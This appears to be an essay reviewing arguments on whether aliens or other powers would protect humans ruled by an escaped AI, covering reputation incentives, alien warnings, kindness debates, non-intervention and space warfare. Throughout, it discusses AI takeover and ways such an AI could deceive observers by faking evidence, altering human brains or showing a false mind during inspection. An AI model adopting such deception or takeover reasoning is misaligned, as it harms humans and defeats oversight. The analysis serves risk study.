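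The project *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, by ukc10014, tested whether existing language models defer to cosmic norms. Its write-up, *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI* (2026), describes 30 dilemmas, based on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myth, in which a model chose between human welfare, less suffering and the presumed wishes of a cosmic host. Models answered first without guidance and then with a set of principles that gave the host either a 10 or a 90 percent chance of existing. Without guidance, Google's Gemini 3 Pro put the host first 18 percent of the time, compared with 3 to 7 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus models and 0 to 11 percent for OpenAI's GPT models. The 90 percent principles raised Gemini's figure by 17 percentage points, and the 10 percent principles lowered it by 15. Claude Opus 4.6 rose by only 3 points under the 90 percent principles. Gemini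 rose most, by 25 points, with principles that left out aliens and simulations and asked it to choose a policy for many similar agents. The differences between companies' models suggest that deference depends partly on training. However, most of these figures come from three runs, language models wrote the dilemmas, and the models tested have since been superseded. Because the dilemmas set the host's wishes against human welfare, the more deferential models were often less protective of humans.

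### Why living humans would prove little

A sacrifice is evidence of good character only if an untrustworthy person would be unwilling to make it. A billionaire who gives ten dollars to charity has not shown that he is generous. Similarly, keeping humans alive might take so little of a ruling AI's resources that even an untrustworthy AI would be willing to do it.

Suppose an outside power believes that half of all ruling AIs keep their agreements and the other half break them whenever they would benefit. Suppose also that gaining the power's trust is worth 1 percent of an AI's resources, and keeping humans alive takes a billionth of them. Both kinds of AI will then keep humans alive to gain that trust. When the power arrives and finds living humans, it should still think there is a 50 percent chance that the AI is trustworthy.

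This could still be enough to save people. If every AI that thinks ahead spares its makers, one that kills them will stand out as reckless, and each AI will spare its humans to avoid standing out. But this works only if the outside power is willing to deal with an AI that has an even chance of cheating. If the power needed to be 80 percent sure that the AI wouldn't cheat, the survival of its humans wouldn't be persuasive enough, and the AI would gain nothing by sparing them.

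To prove more, a trustworthy AI would have to give humans more than a ruthless one would. In this example that means more than 1 percent of its resources, or over ten million times what humans need to survive. The trustworthy AI might also care about humans a little, and value whatever it gives them at half of what it gives up. Giving them 1.5 percent would then leave it only 0.75 percent worse off by its own values, and it would gain 1 percent from the power's trust. A ruthless AI would lose 1.5 percent to gain 1, so it would refuse. Any gift between 1 and 2 percent would distinguish the two.

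A ruthless AI might value trust more than a trustworthy one does, though. If it could gain another 2 percent by betraying its neighbour later, it would give humans up to 3 percent. The trustworthy AI would give at most 2 percent, so no gift it was willing to make could distinguish it from the ruthless one. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why fear of judgement could keep humans alive much more easily than it could give them good lives.

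The example also assumes that an AI that is kind to humans is more likely to keep its word to other powers. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares dispute this in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI could rob humans and still deal honestly with other AIs, which would understand the difference, just as people who see a farmer take eggs from a hen don't conclude that he is a thief. They are discussing AIs that share the Earth, but their point applies equally to aliens.

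In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive takes the opposite view. The other 49 American states could change the law and seize Alaska's wealth, roughly a trillion dollars, and Alaska could not stop them by force. Guive thinks they don't mainly because nobody's property would seem safe afterwards. If a group of AIs robbed humans, each AI in the group would similarly wonder whether it was next.

The analogy works because the other states are a lot like Alaska. An outside power would have the same worry only if it could imagine being as weak as the humans. A power weaker than the ruling AI would have good reason to care how the AI treats those at its mercy, but would have little to offer the AI or threaten it with. A much stronger power could do more but would have less to fear. The argument from reputation therefore works best between powers that are fairly evenly matched and can't be sure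 which will be stronger later.

### Checking how the humans live

An outside power would also need to find out how the AI had treated its humans. If the AI had spread at half the speed of light for 200 million years before contact, its border would be 100 million light-years from Earth. News from Earth would take 100 million years to reach the border, and an inspector would take at least as long to reach Earth. The AI could move some humans closer to the border, but then it would be choosing which humans the inspector saw.

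The AI could also fabricate evidence of how it treats humans. It would control every record made since the takeover and could simulate a thriving human world in great detail. If outside powers expected this, they might not bother to ask for evidence, and the AI would then have no reputation to gain by treating humans well.

This kind of fraud is less attractive because keeping humans alive takes few resources. In the earlier example, the AI would save a billionth of its resources by killing the humans and faking their existence, but it would lose 1 percent if the outside power found out. It should keep real humans alive unless the chance of discovery is below one in ten million. But if treating them well took half a percent of its resources, the AI would do better to fake the good treatment unless the chance of discovery was above 50 percent.

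Real humans could mislead a visitor too. An AI could alter their brains so that they smiled and said they were happy, or breed them over millions of years to be content with whatever it gave them. To detect this, the visitor would need to know what humans had been like before the takeover, and the AI might hold the only surviving brain scans and records. Even if the AI were honest and these greatly changed humans were truly happy, the visitor would have to decide whether the AI had cared for them or remade them for its own convenience.

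An AI that had treated humans well would want others to be able to confirm it. It might welcome observers early, or scatter records that would be hard to alter later. These steps would help if outsiders arrived while the original humans or their near descendants were still alive. But a visitor who arrived after hundreds of millions of years would still depend largely on what the AI had chosen to preserve.

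Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs might not need such indirect evidence about one another, because they might be able to inspect each other's minds to see whether the other was honest. If that proved too hard, they could redesign themselves to be easier to read, or jointly oversee building a new AI that both trusted to represent them. An outside power that could do any of this wouldn't have to infer the ruling AI's character from the condition of its humans, so the AI would have less reason to keep them.

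Opening one's mind to a stranger is dangerous, however, because it could reveal goals, abilities and weaknesses. Neither side would know at first which was more advanced, and the more capable one might display a convincing but false mind while it studied the other's real one. Living humans would be evidence that the AI could show without exposing itself.

That reply gives an AI a reason to be wary of inspection, but it doesn't show that humans are good evidence, because an AI clever enough to fake its own mind could probably fake contented people too. The danger also seems smaller if both sides build a new AI together, since neither would have to let the other inspect its mind, although each would still have to watch for hidden flaws in the design. Inspection could also help humans if the outside power cared about them, because examining the AI's mind might reveal how it had really treated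 them.

### Telling other civilizations in advance

Some people have suggested that humans could strengthen the AI's fear of judgement by contacting potential judges before any takeover. In *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create*, the economist James Miller and Turchin (2025) propose broadcasting a warning that Earth may soon produce a hostile superintelligence, and that other civilizations should never run code or build machines from instructions sent from Earth until they have checked who is in charge. They worry that an AI could spread faster by radio than by ship if it tricked listeners into building a copy of it. Turchin had examined such attacks in *The Global Catastrophic Risks*, which traces the idea to Fred Hoyle's novel *A for Andromeda*.

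The message would also contain a rule that aliens should treat an AI more favourably if it had treated its creators well, and that humans would do the same for any AI the aliens built. Miller and Turchin hope that a ruling AI would then have some incentive to give humans decent lives. They also argue that a warning would make a takeover slightly less attractive by slowing the AI's later expansion.

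The senders would aim the warning partly at the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light-years away, because any aliens nearby probably know about Earth already. If the warning forced the AI to send ships instead of a signal, and the ships travelled at 90 percent of the speed of light, listeners in Andromeda would have about 280,000 years to prepare. The AI would have to wait about five million years for a reply before it could conclude that nobody there had heard.

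In the discussion below *Warning Aliens*, Turchin adds that the message could ask for help. A civilization much older than ours would hardly need a warning about AI, but it might be able to help the people who sent it. He also thinks the message would mark Earth's AI in advance as possibly hostile, so the AI would have to work harder to appear friendly. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Warning Aliens*, a defender of the plan compares it to shouting out of an open window that a man called Jack is in the room, about to kill you, when neither you nor Jack knows whether the police are outside.

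An earlier proposal, *Mitigating the damage from unaligned ASI by cooperating with aliens*, adds a threat. Humans would announce that if they succeeded in building an AI that shared their values, it would go to war with any AI it met that did not share the values of that AI's makers, or deliberately create things that AI hated. It would also treat an AI that did share its makers' values as an enemy if those makers had heard the announcement and failed to make the same commitment. Each AI would prove its commitment by letting the other inspect its code.

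The proposal includes a rough estimate of how much a ruling AI would concede to avoid such a war. If AIs expand at the same speed in all directions, the space each controls grows with the cube of its age. If the chance of winning a war is proportional to resources, an AI that meets a rival half its age has eight times as much and faces a one-in-nine chance of losing. It might then give its makers up to a ninth of what it has to remove that risk. That is vastly more than a billionth, but it depends on the assumption about war. If war between such powers favours the defender, the AI would have reason to concede much less.

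Nobody knows how to deliver such a message. According to the earlier proposal, Earth's radio signals would be readable for only a few hundred light-years. At the distance of Andromeda, a signal is a hundred million times fainter than at 250 light-years. Turchin answered that a focused beam would carry further and that advanced civilizations would have bigger receivers. When other commenters asked for a calculation of the power and antennas required, he said specialists probably had one. He reported an AI's answer that a large radio telescope might be enough for a civilization like ours at Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the sun. He knew of no test of whether a stranger could decode CosmicOS, an artificial language that he and Miller suggest using.

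Even a readable message might not be useful to the civilizations it was meant to warn. Those far behind ours couldn't receive it, while those far ahead would probably know about dangerous AI already and might have had probes watching Earth for a very long time. One commenter estimated that a species could both receive the warning and benefit from it during a period of a couple of centuries. Another pointed out that the message might give the idea of building an artificial mind to a civilization that had never thought of it.

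Some people also think that announcing ourselves is dangerous in itself. Under the *dark forest* hypothesis, civilizations stay hidden because whoever finds them may strike first for fear of being attacked. The Daily Maverick (2024) uses this reasoning to argue against broadcasting at all, and quotes the scientist Jared Diamond's warning that aliens might treat us as humans have treated unfamiliar peoples and apes, for example by conquering, enslaving or dissecting us.

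Miller and Turchin reply that Earth's atmosphere has shown signs of life for hundreds of millions of years, so anyone able to harm us almost certainly knows that the planet is inhabited. This argument is weaker than it looks, because oxygen in the air reveals life but not technology. A deliberate message would also reveal to a fearful neighbour that Earth had people with transmitters who expected to build something dangerous. Miller and Turchin add that humans will almost certainly have built a superintelligence by the time anyone could respond. This argument is stronger for Andromeda than for a nearby star, from which a response could arrive within decades.

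The warning could do harm even if humans kept control of their AI, because aliens who received it might distrust everything Earth sent afterwards.

The plan's defenders care less about who hears the message than about its effect on the AI, which would read about it in its training data. But an AI capable of taking over the world could work out how far the signal had travelled and whether anyone was likely to have understood it. It would also have read *Warning Aliens* and many other texts that suggest someone might judge it one day. A broadcast would give it further reason to expect judgment only if it thought there was a real chance somebody had received the message.

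## The view that outsiders would not care or would not intervene

Other civilizations would pay for humans, or judge the AI by how it treats them, only if they took an interest in those humans. Sceptics doubt that many would. They add that even a sympathetic civilization might decide that it had no right to interfere, or that interfering would make things worse.

### How many outside powers would be escaped AIs

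Soares guesses that about a third of technologically advanced alien species accidentally destroy themselves with AI. He admits he has little argument for this figure. The problem seems to him hard but not extremely hard, and he suspects that many species would be smarter or better coordinated than humans when they faced it. A species with a hive mind, for example, wouldn't need to rush.

Even if he is right, escaped AIs could make up more than a third of the powers that a ruling AI would meet. An escaped AI would usually want to spread, because more resources help with almost any goal, but a civilization that kept control of its AI might choose to stay at home. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson argues that such a civilization might ban interstellar settlement because distant colonies could develop different values, multiply without limit and outcompete the industries at home,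 and no government could supervise them across many light-years. Suppose that a third of civilizations lose control to AIs, that all those AIs expand, and that half of the other civilizations ban expansion. Escaped AIs would then be half of the expanding powers.

The share could be far higher. If AI is as hard to control as Soares supposed in his objection to the insurance pool, almost every power the ruling AI met would be another escaped AI.

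An escaped AI would not necessarily side with the ruling AI. Bostrom points out that AIs with different goals, each wanting as many resources as possible, would be rivals. They might prefer humans to stay in charge of Earth, because humans are easier to satisfy. Most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 percent chance of a hundred. An escaped AI might therefore want humans back in power for its own convenience, but it would first have to remove a powerful rival. If that proved impractical, it would have no reason to protect the humans.

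The remaining powers, living species and AIs faithful to them, might not be kind either. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, are more hopeful, suggesting that uncooperative civilizations tend to destroy themselves, so those old enough to explore the galaxy may have outgrown aggression. They also suspect that very rapid expansion leads to ecological collapse, which would leave mostly slower and more careful civilizations. But they accept that a civilization could spread as fast as it sustainably can and consume whatever it reaches. A civilization could also cooperate with its equals for millions of years without taking any interest in the powerless.

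### Whether slight kindness is common

Keeping humans alive takes so few resources that even slight concern from an outside power could matter. In the comments on Soares's essay *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Christiano and Soares argued about how common such concern is. They mostly debated whether Earth's own AI would kill everyone, but much of what they said applies to any powerful mind.

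Christiano defines kindness as the share of its resources that an agent would spend helping whatever weak agents exist get what they want. He thinks humans would collectively spend much more than a millionth of their resources this way. He read Soares and Yudkowsky as about 90 percent confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. Humans are the only intelligent minds of this kind that anyone has observed, so he finds it strange to be confident that another mind would be a million times less kind.

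Christiano argues that the more separate preferences a mind has, the more likely at least one of them is to favour weak strangers. A mind with a thousand independent preferences, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being kind, would have at least one kind preference about 63 percent of the time. He thinks that neither evolution nor training would do much to remove such a preference, because a mind that gives away a billionth of what it has is at almost no disadvantage.

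Yudkowsky listed about ten accidents that made humans kind, including the need to trade favours, the use of empathy to predict other people, and religion. Christiano thinks the length of the list weakens Yudkowsky's argument. If kindness depended on a single accident, humans might be a rare exception, but if it depends on ten that add together, their effects will tend to average out, and other species will have helpful accidents of their own.

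Soares argues the opposite in *Niceness is unnatural*. Kindness helped human ancestors form alliances and so leave more children, but other traits could have had the same effect. A creature might instead build a reputation for honesty, have a mind that others could easily read, or merge completely with its allies.

*Human Values Are Contingent* describes one possible origin of human sympathy. Early humans needed to predict one another, and the easiest way was to use their own brains as models of other people's. They didn't fully separate the feelings they imitated from their own, which is why people wince when somebody else drops a rock on a toe. An alien species that was good at arithmetic before it lived in large groups might have tracked kinship exactly instead. Its members would help a sibling who shared half their genes and give less help to a cousin who shared an eighth. They might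 never develop sympathy that could extend to anyone, related or not. Yudkowsky and Soares add that culture mattered too. Christian belief in the equality of souls helped end slavery, and they are not sure that humans would have come to value everyone equally without it.

Soares also doubts that kindness would survive much reflection. A mind that noticed it was kind only to those it could see might resolve the inconsistency by becoming kind to everyone or by ceasing to be kind. An outside power that knew of subjugated humans only through reports would not help them unless it had become kind to everyone.

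Christiano and Soares also disagreed about what counts as help. Soares argued that there are many ways to satisfy a weak creature's preferences, and that most of them would ruin the creature. For example, an AI might grant people's wishes so literally that only the most careful people survived. He suspects that humans who met a young alien species would teach it the meaning of friendship even if it didn't want to learn. Christiano replied that ordinary people who want to help somebody usually ask first, and try something else if the answer is no. Soares moved slightly towards Christiano's view, and came to think there was at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that an escaped AI would keep existing humans and warp them into something it preferred.

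Christiano's argument makes it hard to be confident that a mind has no kindness at all, but it works only if the mind's preferences arise more or less independently. If they all came from one source, such as a single training goal, having a thousand preferences might make kindness little more likely than having one. One commenter argued that competition for resources would also eliminate slight concern for others over many generations of AIs, but noted that a patient AI could avoid this by securing resources first and acting on its other values later. Such an AI would be free to help humans once it stopped expanding, perhaps when it reached another power's border.

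### What the disagreement implies for aliens and for AIs

Christiano says he has no idea which conditions make evolved life kind, and he sees no strong reason to think humans are much kinder than AIs. Developers train AIs to imitate people and reward them for appearing kind, so he thinks the chance that an AI has some kindness might be 50 percent or somewhat lower, but nowhere near zero. If Christiano is right about training, kind aliens would be more likely to build a kind AI, because the AI would presumably learn from them.

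Soares and Yudkowsky see a much larger difference between aliens and AIs than Christiano does. They would be saddened but not shocked to learn that only 1 percent of aliens cared about outsiders like humans, and Yudkowsky has elsewhere suggested a 5 percent chance that unknown aliens would be nice. But both think an alien society is far more likely to be kind than an AI that nobody had managed to make kind. On their view, humans' chance of finding a protector depends heavily on how many outside powers are escaped AIs, much more than it does on Christiano's view.

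A civilization could make good use of its own galaxies and still have no interest in anyone else's captives. Soares expects most aliens to create a much better future in their own territory than an escaped AI would, though a much worse one than humans would with the help of a friendly superintelligence. He also puts the odds at two or three to one against many advanced alien species having conscious experience. A civilization without conscious experience might see no reason to relieve suffering.

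He tentatively guesses that many aliens would trade with humans grudgingly and would kill them if humans were weaker, while a smaller share would be friendly. Subjugated humans would be weaker and have nothing to trade, so the grudging aliens would trade with the ruling AI instead.

### Whales, seals and exported cattle

Human states sometimes negotiate over creatures that take no part in the talks. Governments signed the international whaling convention of 1946 largely to keep the whaling industry supplied with whales. By 1982 enough of them wanted to protect whales that the International Whaling Commission voted to pause commercial whaling. Australia later took Japan to the International Court of Justice over Antarctic whaling and won in 2014. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

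In 2009 the European Union banned most trade in seal products because many Europeans opposed how hunters killed seals. Canada and Norway challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization, whose appeal judges accepted in 2014 that moral concern about seals could justify such a ban, although they objected to some of its exceptions. In 2011 Australia suspended exports of live cattle to Indonesia for about a month after a television programme showed cruelty in Indonesian slaughterhouses. When trade resumed, exporters had to track their animals all the way to slaughter, but the rules covered only cattle that Australia had sold.

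Concern for animals has led governments to sue, refuse to buy and attach conditions to a sale, even though few voters often think about whales or seals. But governments did not go to war over these animals, and they do much less for the billions of farm animals in other countries. Subjugated humans would be more like those farm animals than like whales, which often swim in waters that no state owns.

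One commenter on the exchange between Christiano and Soares objected that people spend far more on eating animals than on protecting them. An agent that cares only slightly about a creature tends to put its own use for that creature first. An outside power would face less of a conflict, because the humans would be living on the ruling AI's resources, not the outside power's. It could be kinder to them than most people are to cows, provided it didn't want them for something else.

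### How selfish and universalist outsiders would treat humans

Baum and colleagues distinguish selfish civilizations, which value only their own lives, welfare or achievements, from universalist ones, which value the same things wherever they occur. They apply this distinction to aliens who find humans living freely on Earth. It is less clear what either kind of civilization would do if an AI already ruled the humans.

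A selfish power would want humans only if it could use them. Baum and colleagues doubt that a civilization capable of interstellar travel would need humans for food or labour, but they think it might want them as pets, customers or entertainment. They quote the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's remark that people keep sea lions in captivity partly because the animals can balance balls on their noses. Humans might likewise have a rare talent they have never noticed. A selfish power might buy them for it and treat them well or badly, depending on what kept them useful. If it found no such talent, it would leave them with the ruling AI.

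A universalist power would not necessarily protect humans, because its behaviour would depend on what it valued. If it wanted as many lives as possible, it might ask the AI to replace humans with creatures that needed less energy. If it wanted happiness, it might accept the AI altering human brains to keep people content. Baum and colleagues also imagine a power that values civilizations themselves, or their variety. Such a power would have a good reason to want human civilization to survive, and perhaps to govern itself again.

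Impartiality could also work against the humans. An outsider that cared equally about all beings would have to weigh the ruling AI's interests alongside the humans' if it thought the AI had interests that mattered, and the AI could be vastly larger than they are. It would also consider what else it could do with whatever the AI demanded for the humans' freedom. If the AI demanded a galaxy, the outsider might produce far more happiness by keeping the galaxy and filling it with happy beings. An outsider with a particular pity for captives would probably give up more to free them than a perfectly impartial one.

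Baum and colleagues briefly consider whether a second civilization might learn that hostile aliens are attacking humans and come to help. They call this rather unlikely and better suited to entertainment. They don't estimate the odds or consider a rescue from an AI that humans built, so their doubt adds only a little to the sceptics' case.

### Watching without interfering

Some civilizations might care about humans and still leave them alone. The astronomer John Ball proposed in *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973) that intelligent life may be almost everywhere, and that humans see no sign of it because others have set Earth aside as a wilderness area or zoo. *The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment* (Nielsen, 2015) quotes Ball's prediction that humans will never find these watchers, because they want to stay hidden and have the technology to do so.

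In *Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, Ball (1985) distinguishes the zoo hypothesis from indifference. Indifferent aliens know about humans but ignore them because humans pose no threat and have nothing they want. Ball considers this likely but unpopular, since people like to feel important. Under the zoo hypothesis, aliens are interested in humans but deliberately hold back. They might do so because full contact would end humanity's own intellectual development. Humans would have little left to discover and would spend their time learning what others already knew.

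A takeover would remove most of this reason for restraint, because the AI would already have ended humanity's independent development. But the watchers might see the AI as the next stage in Earth's history and leave it alone too. Baum and colleagues suggest that watchers may be waiting for Earth to reach some milestone before they reveal themselves. If that milestone is advanced technology, they might reveal themselves to the ruling AI rather than to humans.

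Watchers already here would also have seen the takeover. If nobody stopped it, this would be evidence that there were no watchers or that they don't step in even when a species loses its future. They might still act if the AI began treating the humans much worse, but the survivors would have less reason to expect them to. If contact is as distant as Hanson and colleagues estimate, nearby watchers are unlikely in any case. A decision to hold back would then matter mainly when two expanding powers met.

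Bostrom gives other reasons why outsiders might not intervene. Interfering might defeat the purpose of a simulation, and some religious traditions hold that God refrains from intervening to leave room for free will. He also warns that clumsy meddling can do harm. Outsiders sometimes help in human wars by sending aid, encouraging both sides to obey the laws of war, or proposing a settlement, but they can also make a conflict worse and get drawn into it.

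A careful civilization would worry that intervening could harm the humans it meant to protect. If it threatened the ruling AI, the AI might hide the humans, use them as hostages or kill them to end the dispute. Offering payment would be less dangerous, although it could teach the AI that captives are valuable. The risk of harm is therefore a stronger reason to avoid threats than to avoid intervening at all.

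### Is subjugation by one's own creation an internal affair?

An outside power might also believe it had no right to interfere in how another civilization is governed. Human philosophers and governments have long argued about this, although aliens might not share any of their assumptions.

In *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that foreigners should generally not free a people from its own rulers, because people who didn't value liberty enough to fight for it would soon lose it again. He allowed foreigners to help a people struggling against foreign rule or against a local tyrant whom foreign troops kept in power, and to end a long civil war that neither side could win. But he applied these rules only between nations he considered civilized, and he defended British rule in India. A civilization far more advanced than humanity could likewise consider humans uncivilized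 and exclude them from its rules.

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer developed Mill's argument. He holds that a political community has the right to settle its own affairs, even badly. He makes exceptions when a distinct community is already fighting to leave a state, when another foreign power has intervened first, and when a government enslaves or massacres people on such a scale that talk of self-determination becomes meaningless.

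At a United Nations summit in 2005, states accepted a responsibility to protect people from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. Each state is responsible first for protecting its own population. States also said they were ready to act together through the Security Council, case by case, if a state manifestly failed to do this and peaceful means were inadequate. They did not extend the principle to every people that lacks political power.

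Mill's main reason for staying out would not apply to humans under a ruling AI. They might value freedom intensely but have no chance of winning it. If they never rebelled, that could be because the AI was too strong or had bred them to be obedient.

Whether the AI would count as a foreign ruler is less clear. Humans built it on Earth and trained it on their own writing, so an outsider could see the takeover as a domestic coup. But Walzer, in defending self-determination, assumes that a people and its government share some political life. An AI that keeps humans in a shelter while it settles other galaxies shares very little with them. In this respect it resembles a colonial power more than a local dictator, so the case for treating its rule as an internal affair is weak.

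An outside power might instead think the AI was humanity's rightful successor. Some people already see AI this way. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, also by Yudkowsky and Soares, quotes the AI researcher Richard Sutton asking whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. A civilization whose own machines had replaced its founders might ask the same question.

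Even if an outside power rejected all these excuses, rules like those of human states would protect humans only from the worst treatment. They would justify intervention to stop slavery or mass killing, but probably not to help a comfortable population without any power, especially if it had stopped resisting millions of years earlier. The killings during the takeover would also be long past by then, and the exceptions to non-intervention exist mainly to stop ongoing abuses.

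The ruling AI's expansion could not be an internal affair, because it would affect other civilizations. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an escaped AI tearing apart the stars that young alien civilizations depend on. Other powers would be entitled to stop such an expansion, but their aim would be to protect themselves and their neighbours rather than the humans. They could make peace once the AI agreed to a border, and leave the humans under its rule.

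Mill and Walzer were writing mainly about armed intervention, so their arguments give an outside power little reason against buying the humans' freedom or setting conditions on trade with the AI. Soares considers a similar case, in which humans discover that an alien species is about to wipe out a weaker one inside its own territory. He thinks the humans should protect the weaker species by trade, because war would be wasteful.

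### How rare concern would have to be

Since a few patrons could be enough, sceptics must show that almost no outside power would care and act. If civilizations started at the same time in random places and spread equally fast in every direction, each would eventually border about 15 others on average. If 1 percent of powers cared about humans enough to help, there would be a 14 percent chance that at least one of the ruling AI's 15 neighbours would be among them. If 5 percent cared, the chance would be 54 percent. If a third of the neighbours were escaped AIs with no kindness and 5 percent of the rest cared, it would be about 40 percent.

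These figures rest on the assumption that each neighbour's concern is independent of the others', which may be wrong. Most of the neighbours might be kind if kindness depends on something that nearly all evolved species share, but perhaps none would be if it depends on a peculiarity of primates. A friendly civilization further away could also pay a neighbour to bargain for the humans, although each intermediary would want a share of the payment.

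Some members of a civilization could help humans even if the rest did not care. Baum and colleagues point out that an alien population could be as divided as the human one. If only 1 percent of civilizations are kind, the ruling AI will probably never border one. But if every civilization has a kind 1 percent, there could be potential patrons across every border, as long as they control some resources and their governments let them deal with the AI.

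On the assumptions used here, the chance of a patron among the neighbours stays below 5 percent only if fewer than about one in 300 outside powers contain anyone both willing and able to help. Soares and Yudkowsky's pessimistic figure of 1 percent for aliens is not low enough by itself. To get below one in 300, sceptics would have to assume that more than two-thirds of outside powers are escaped AIs without any kindness, that most of the aliens who cared would hold back, or that kindness is even rarer than Soares and Yudkowsky fear.

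## Whether an outside power could free humans by force

An outside power that cared about subjugated humans might try to free them from the ruling AI by force. In a November 2025 essay, *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that attacks on a well-prepared galaxy would mostly fail. He writes about conquest and does not discuss rescue, but a rescuer would need the same weapons and face the same defences.

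Millidge imagines two equally strong civilizations that each control a galaxy, use the energy of all its stars and have invented everything physics allows. Nothing travels faster than light, and the galaxies are 2.5 million light-years apart, the distance between the Milky Way and Andromeda. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, who explained the essay in a 2026 video, notes that this distance gives the attacker its best chance, because most galaxies are much further apart.

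### Lasers

The attacker could surround its stars with solar collectors to power lasers, all aimed at one point in the other galaxy. Millidge estimates the lasers' combined power at about 10^35 watts. Tearing Earth apart takes roughly 10^32 joules, so the lasers could do it in about a thousandth of a second. Millidge says ten microseconds, but that doesn't follow from his figures. The defender would have no warning, because nothing could arrive ahead of the light.

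The weakness of lasers is that the attacker has to aim them using old information. It sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive, so the targeting data are about five million years out of date. Stars and planets follow predictable paths over that time, but anything with an engine can change course. If a habitat in open space changes its speed by one metre per second, slower than a walking pace, it will end up about 1.6 × 10^14 metres from where the attacker expected it, or a thousand times the distance from Earth to the sun. With a beam 300 kilometres wide, the attacker would have to search about 10^18 places, which would take 35 million years at a thousand shots a second.

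Millidge therefore advises a civilization that fears attack to extract the hydrogen from stars instead of building around them. It should live in billions of scattered habitats that each carry their own fuel and change course at random.

He makes a serious mistake about the size of the lasers. Light spreads as it travels, an effect called *diffraction*, and it spreads less if it comes from a wider source. The width of the source, or aperture, has to be roughly

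aperture = wavelength × distance / spot size.

For light with a wavelength of one micrometre and a spot 300 kilometres wide, this gives

(10^-6 m × 2.4 × 10^22 m) / (3 × 10^5 m) ≈ 8 × 10^10 m.

The aperture would need to be 80 million kilometres across, about half the distance from Earth to the sun. Millidge says apertures thousands of kilometres across would be enough, but those would be about ten thousand times too small.

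An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, identifies this mistake but gives a required aperture of 10^14 to 10^15 metres, which is over a thousand times too large. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026) also gets the arithmetic wrong. It gives a spot about three light-years across for a laser one kilometre wide aimed at a target as far away as Andromeda, but its formula gives a spot a thousand times narrower. The light would be a million times more intense than the paper states, so its conclusion that lasers are ineffective between galaxies is too strong.

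Even lasers of the size Millidge describes could destroy Earth. From an aperture 5,000 kilometres wide, the light would spread over a spot about five million kilometres across. If the attacker overlapped enough beams to deliver the full 10^35 watts, Earth would still absorb enough energy to break apart within minutes. A galaxy-wide civilization might also be able to build the larger aperture. Millidge expects it to build groups of telescopes spread over a hundred times the distance from Earth to the sun, and his diffraction estimate for those is about right. A laser array with gaps would waste much of its light, though, so it would be harder to build than a telescope array of the same width.

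The anonymous critique also objects that lasers scattered across a galaxy could not stay synchronized during a battle, because signals between them would take thousands of years. But light crosses 80 million kilometres in under five minutes, so each array could coordinate itself, and separate arrays could follow a timetable agreed long in advance. This would work against a planet, whose future position the attacker can calculate, but not against a habitat that keeps changing course.

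### Projectiles

The attacker could instead fire solid objects at close to the speed of light. At 90 percent of light speed, each kilogram carries as much energy as a 28-megaton bomb, according to *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection*, so the projectile needs no explosive. It can also carry sensors and small engines. In the final tens of thousands of years of its flight, it could map the defender's galaxy, choose a target habitat and correct its course, which a laser beam can't do.

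Because projectiles travel more slowly than light, the defender might see them coming. A projectile launched from Andromeda at 90 percent of light speed would arrive more than 250,000 years after the light from its launch. The attacker might hide the launch among its other industrial activity, but a defender that first noticed the projectile at the edge of its own galaxy could still have decades or centuries to respond. Lasers could make the projectile miss without destroying it, by blinding its sensors and boiling off part of its surface to push it sideways. They would fire over short distances, so their targeting data would be recent.

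The anonymous critic objects that this push would take a lot of energy, about 10^20 joules for a projectile of a billion kilograms. But such a projectile carries about 10^26 joules at this speed, so even by the critic's estimate, the defender uses about a millionth of the energy the attacker used. A star like the sun emits 10^20 joules in less than a millionth of a second.

A faster projectile would give less warning. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) describes a vessel so close to light speed that a signal it sends a year before arrival gets there only 0.15 seconds before the vessel. The defender would have to predict its path almost perfectly. But launching each kilogram would take about 8,000 times as much energy as at 90 percent of light speed. The vessel could also move sideways by less than 50,000 kilometres in a year, so it would have little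 chance of following a target that dodged.

An attacker could also try to overwhelm the defences with huge numbers of projectiles and decoys, and Millidge expects some to get through. They would do serious damage but would not destroy a civilization spread across billions of habitats.

### Invasion fleets

To take anything from the defender's galaxy, the attacker would have to send machines that could stop there. Millidge considers invasion the weakest form of attack, for reasons reprinted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution in *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026). The attacker can use lasers at home to speed up its ships, but they must carry fuel for braking because nobody there will help them slow down. Even with an excellent fusion engine, whose exhaust left at a tenth of light speed, slowing from 90 percent of light speed would use about 2.5 million tonnes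 of fuel for each tonne that arrived.

Braking also reveals the fleet, because the ships have to point their exhaust at the galaxy they are approaching, probably for thousands of years. The anonymous critic notes that they could brake without fuel with a magnetic sail, which drags against the thin gas between galaxies. This would solve much of the fuel problem, but both the critic and Millidge expect the drag to produce visible radiation.

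The ships that survived would face an enemy with all its industry nearby, while their reinforcements were millions of years away. Millidge therefore expects invaders to be small machines that land somewhere quiet and build copies of themselves, and to have a real chance only after long bombardment has damaged the defences.

*The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* treats such machines as the strongest weapon because they would use the defender's own materials. In its example, a million of them multiply to 10^17 in about 55,000 years. It argues that the defence fails if even one gets through. If a million arrive and the defender catches each with a probability of 99.9999 percent, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one gets through. This argument works for a mostly empty galaxy. If the ruling AI already has machines around every star, a single machine that got through would have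 to mine and build beside an industry that could destroy it.

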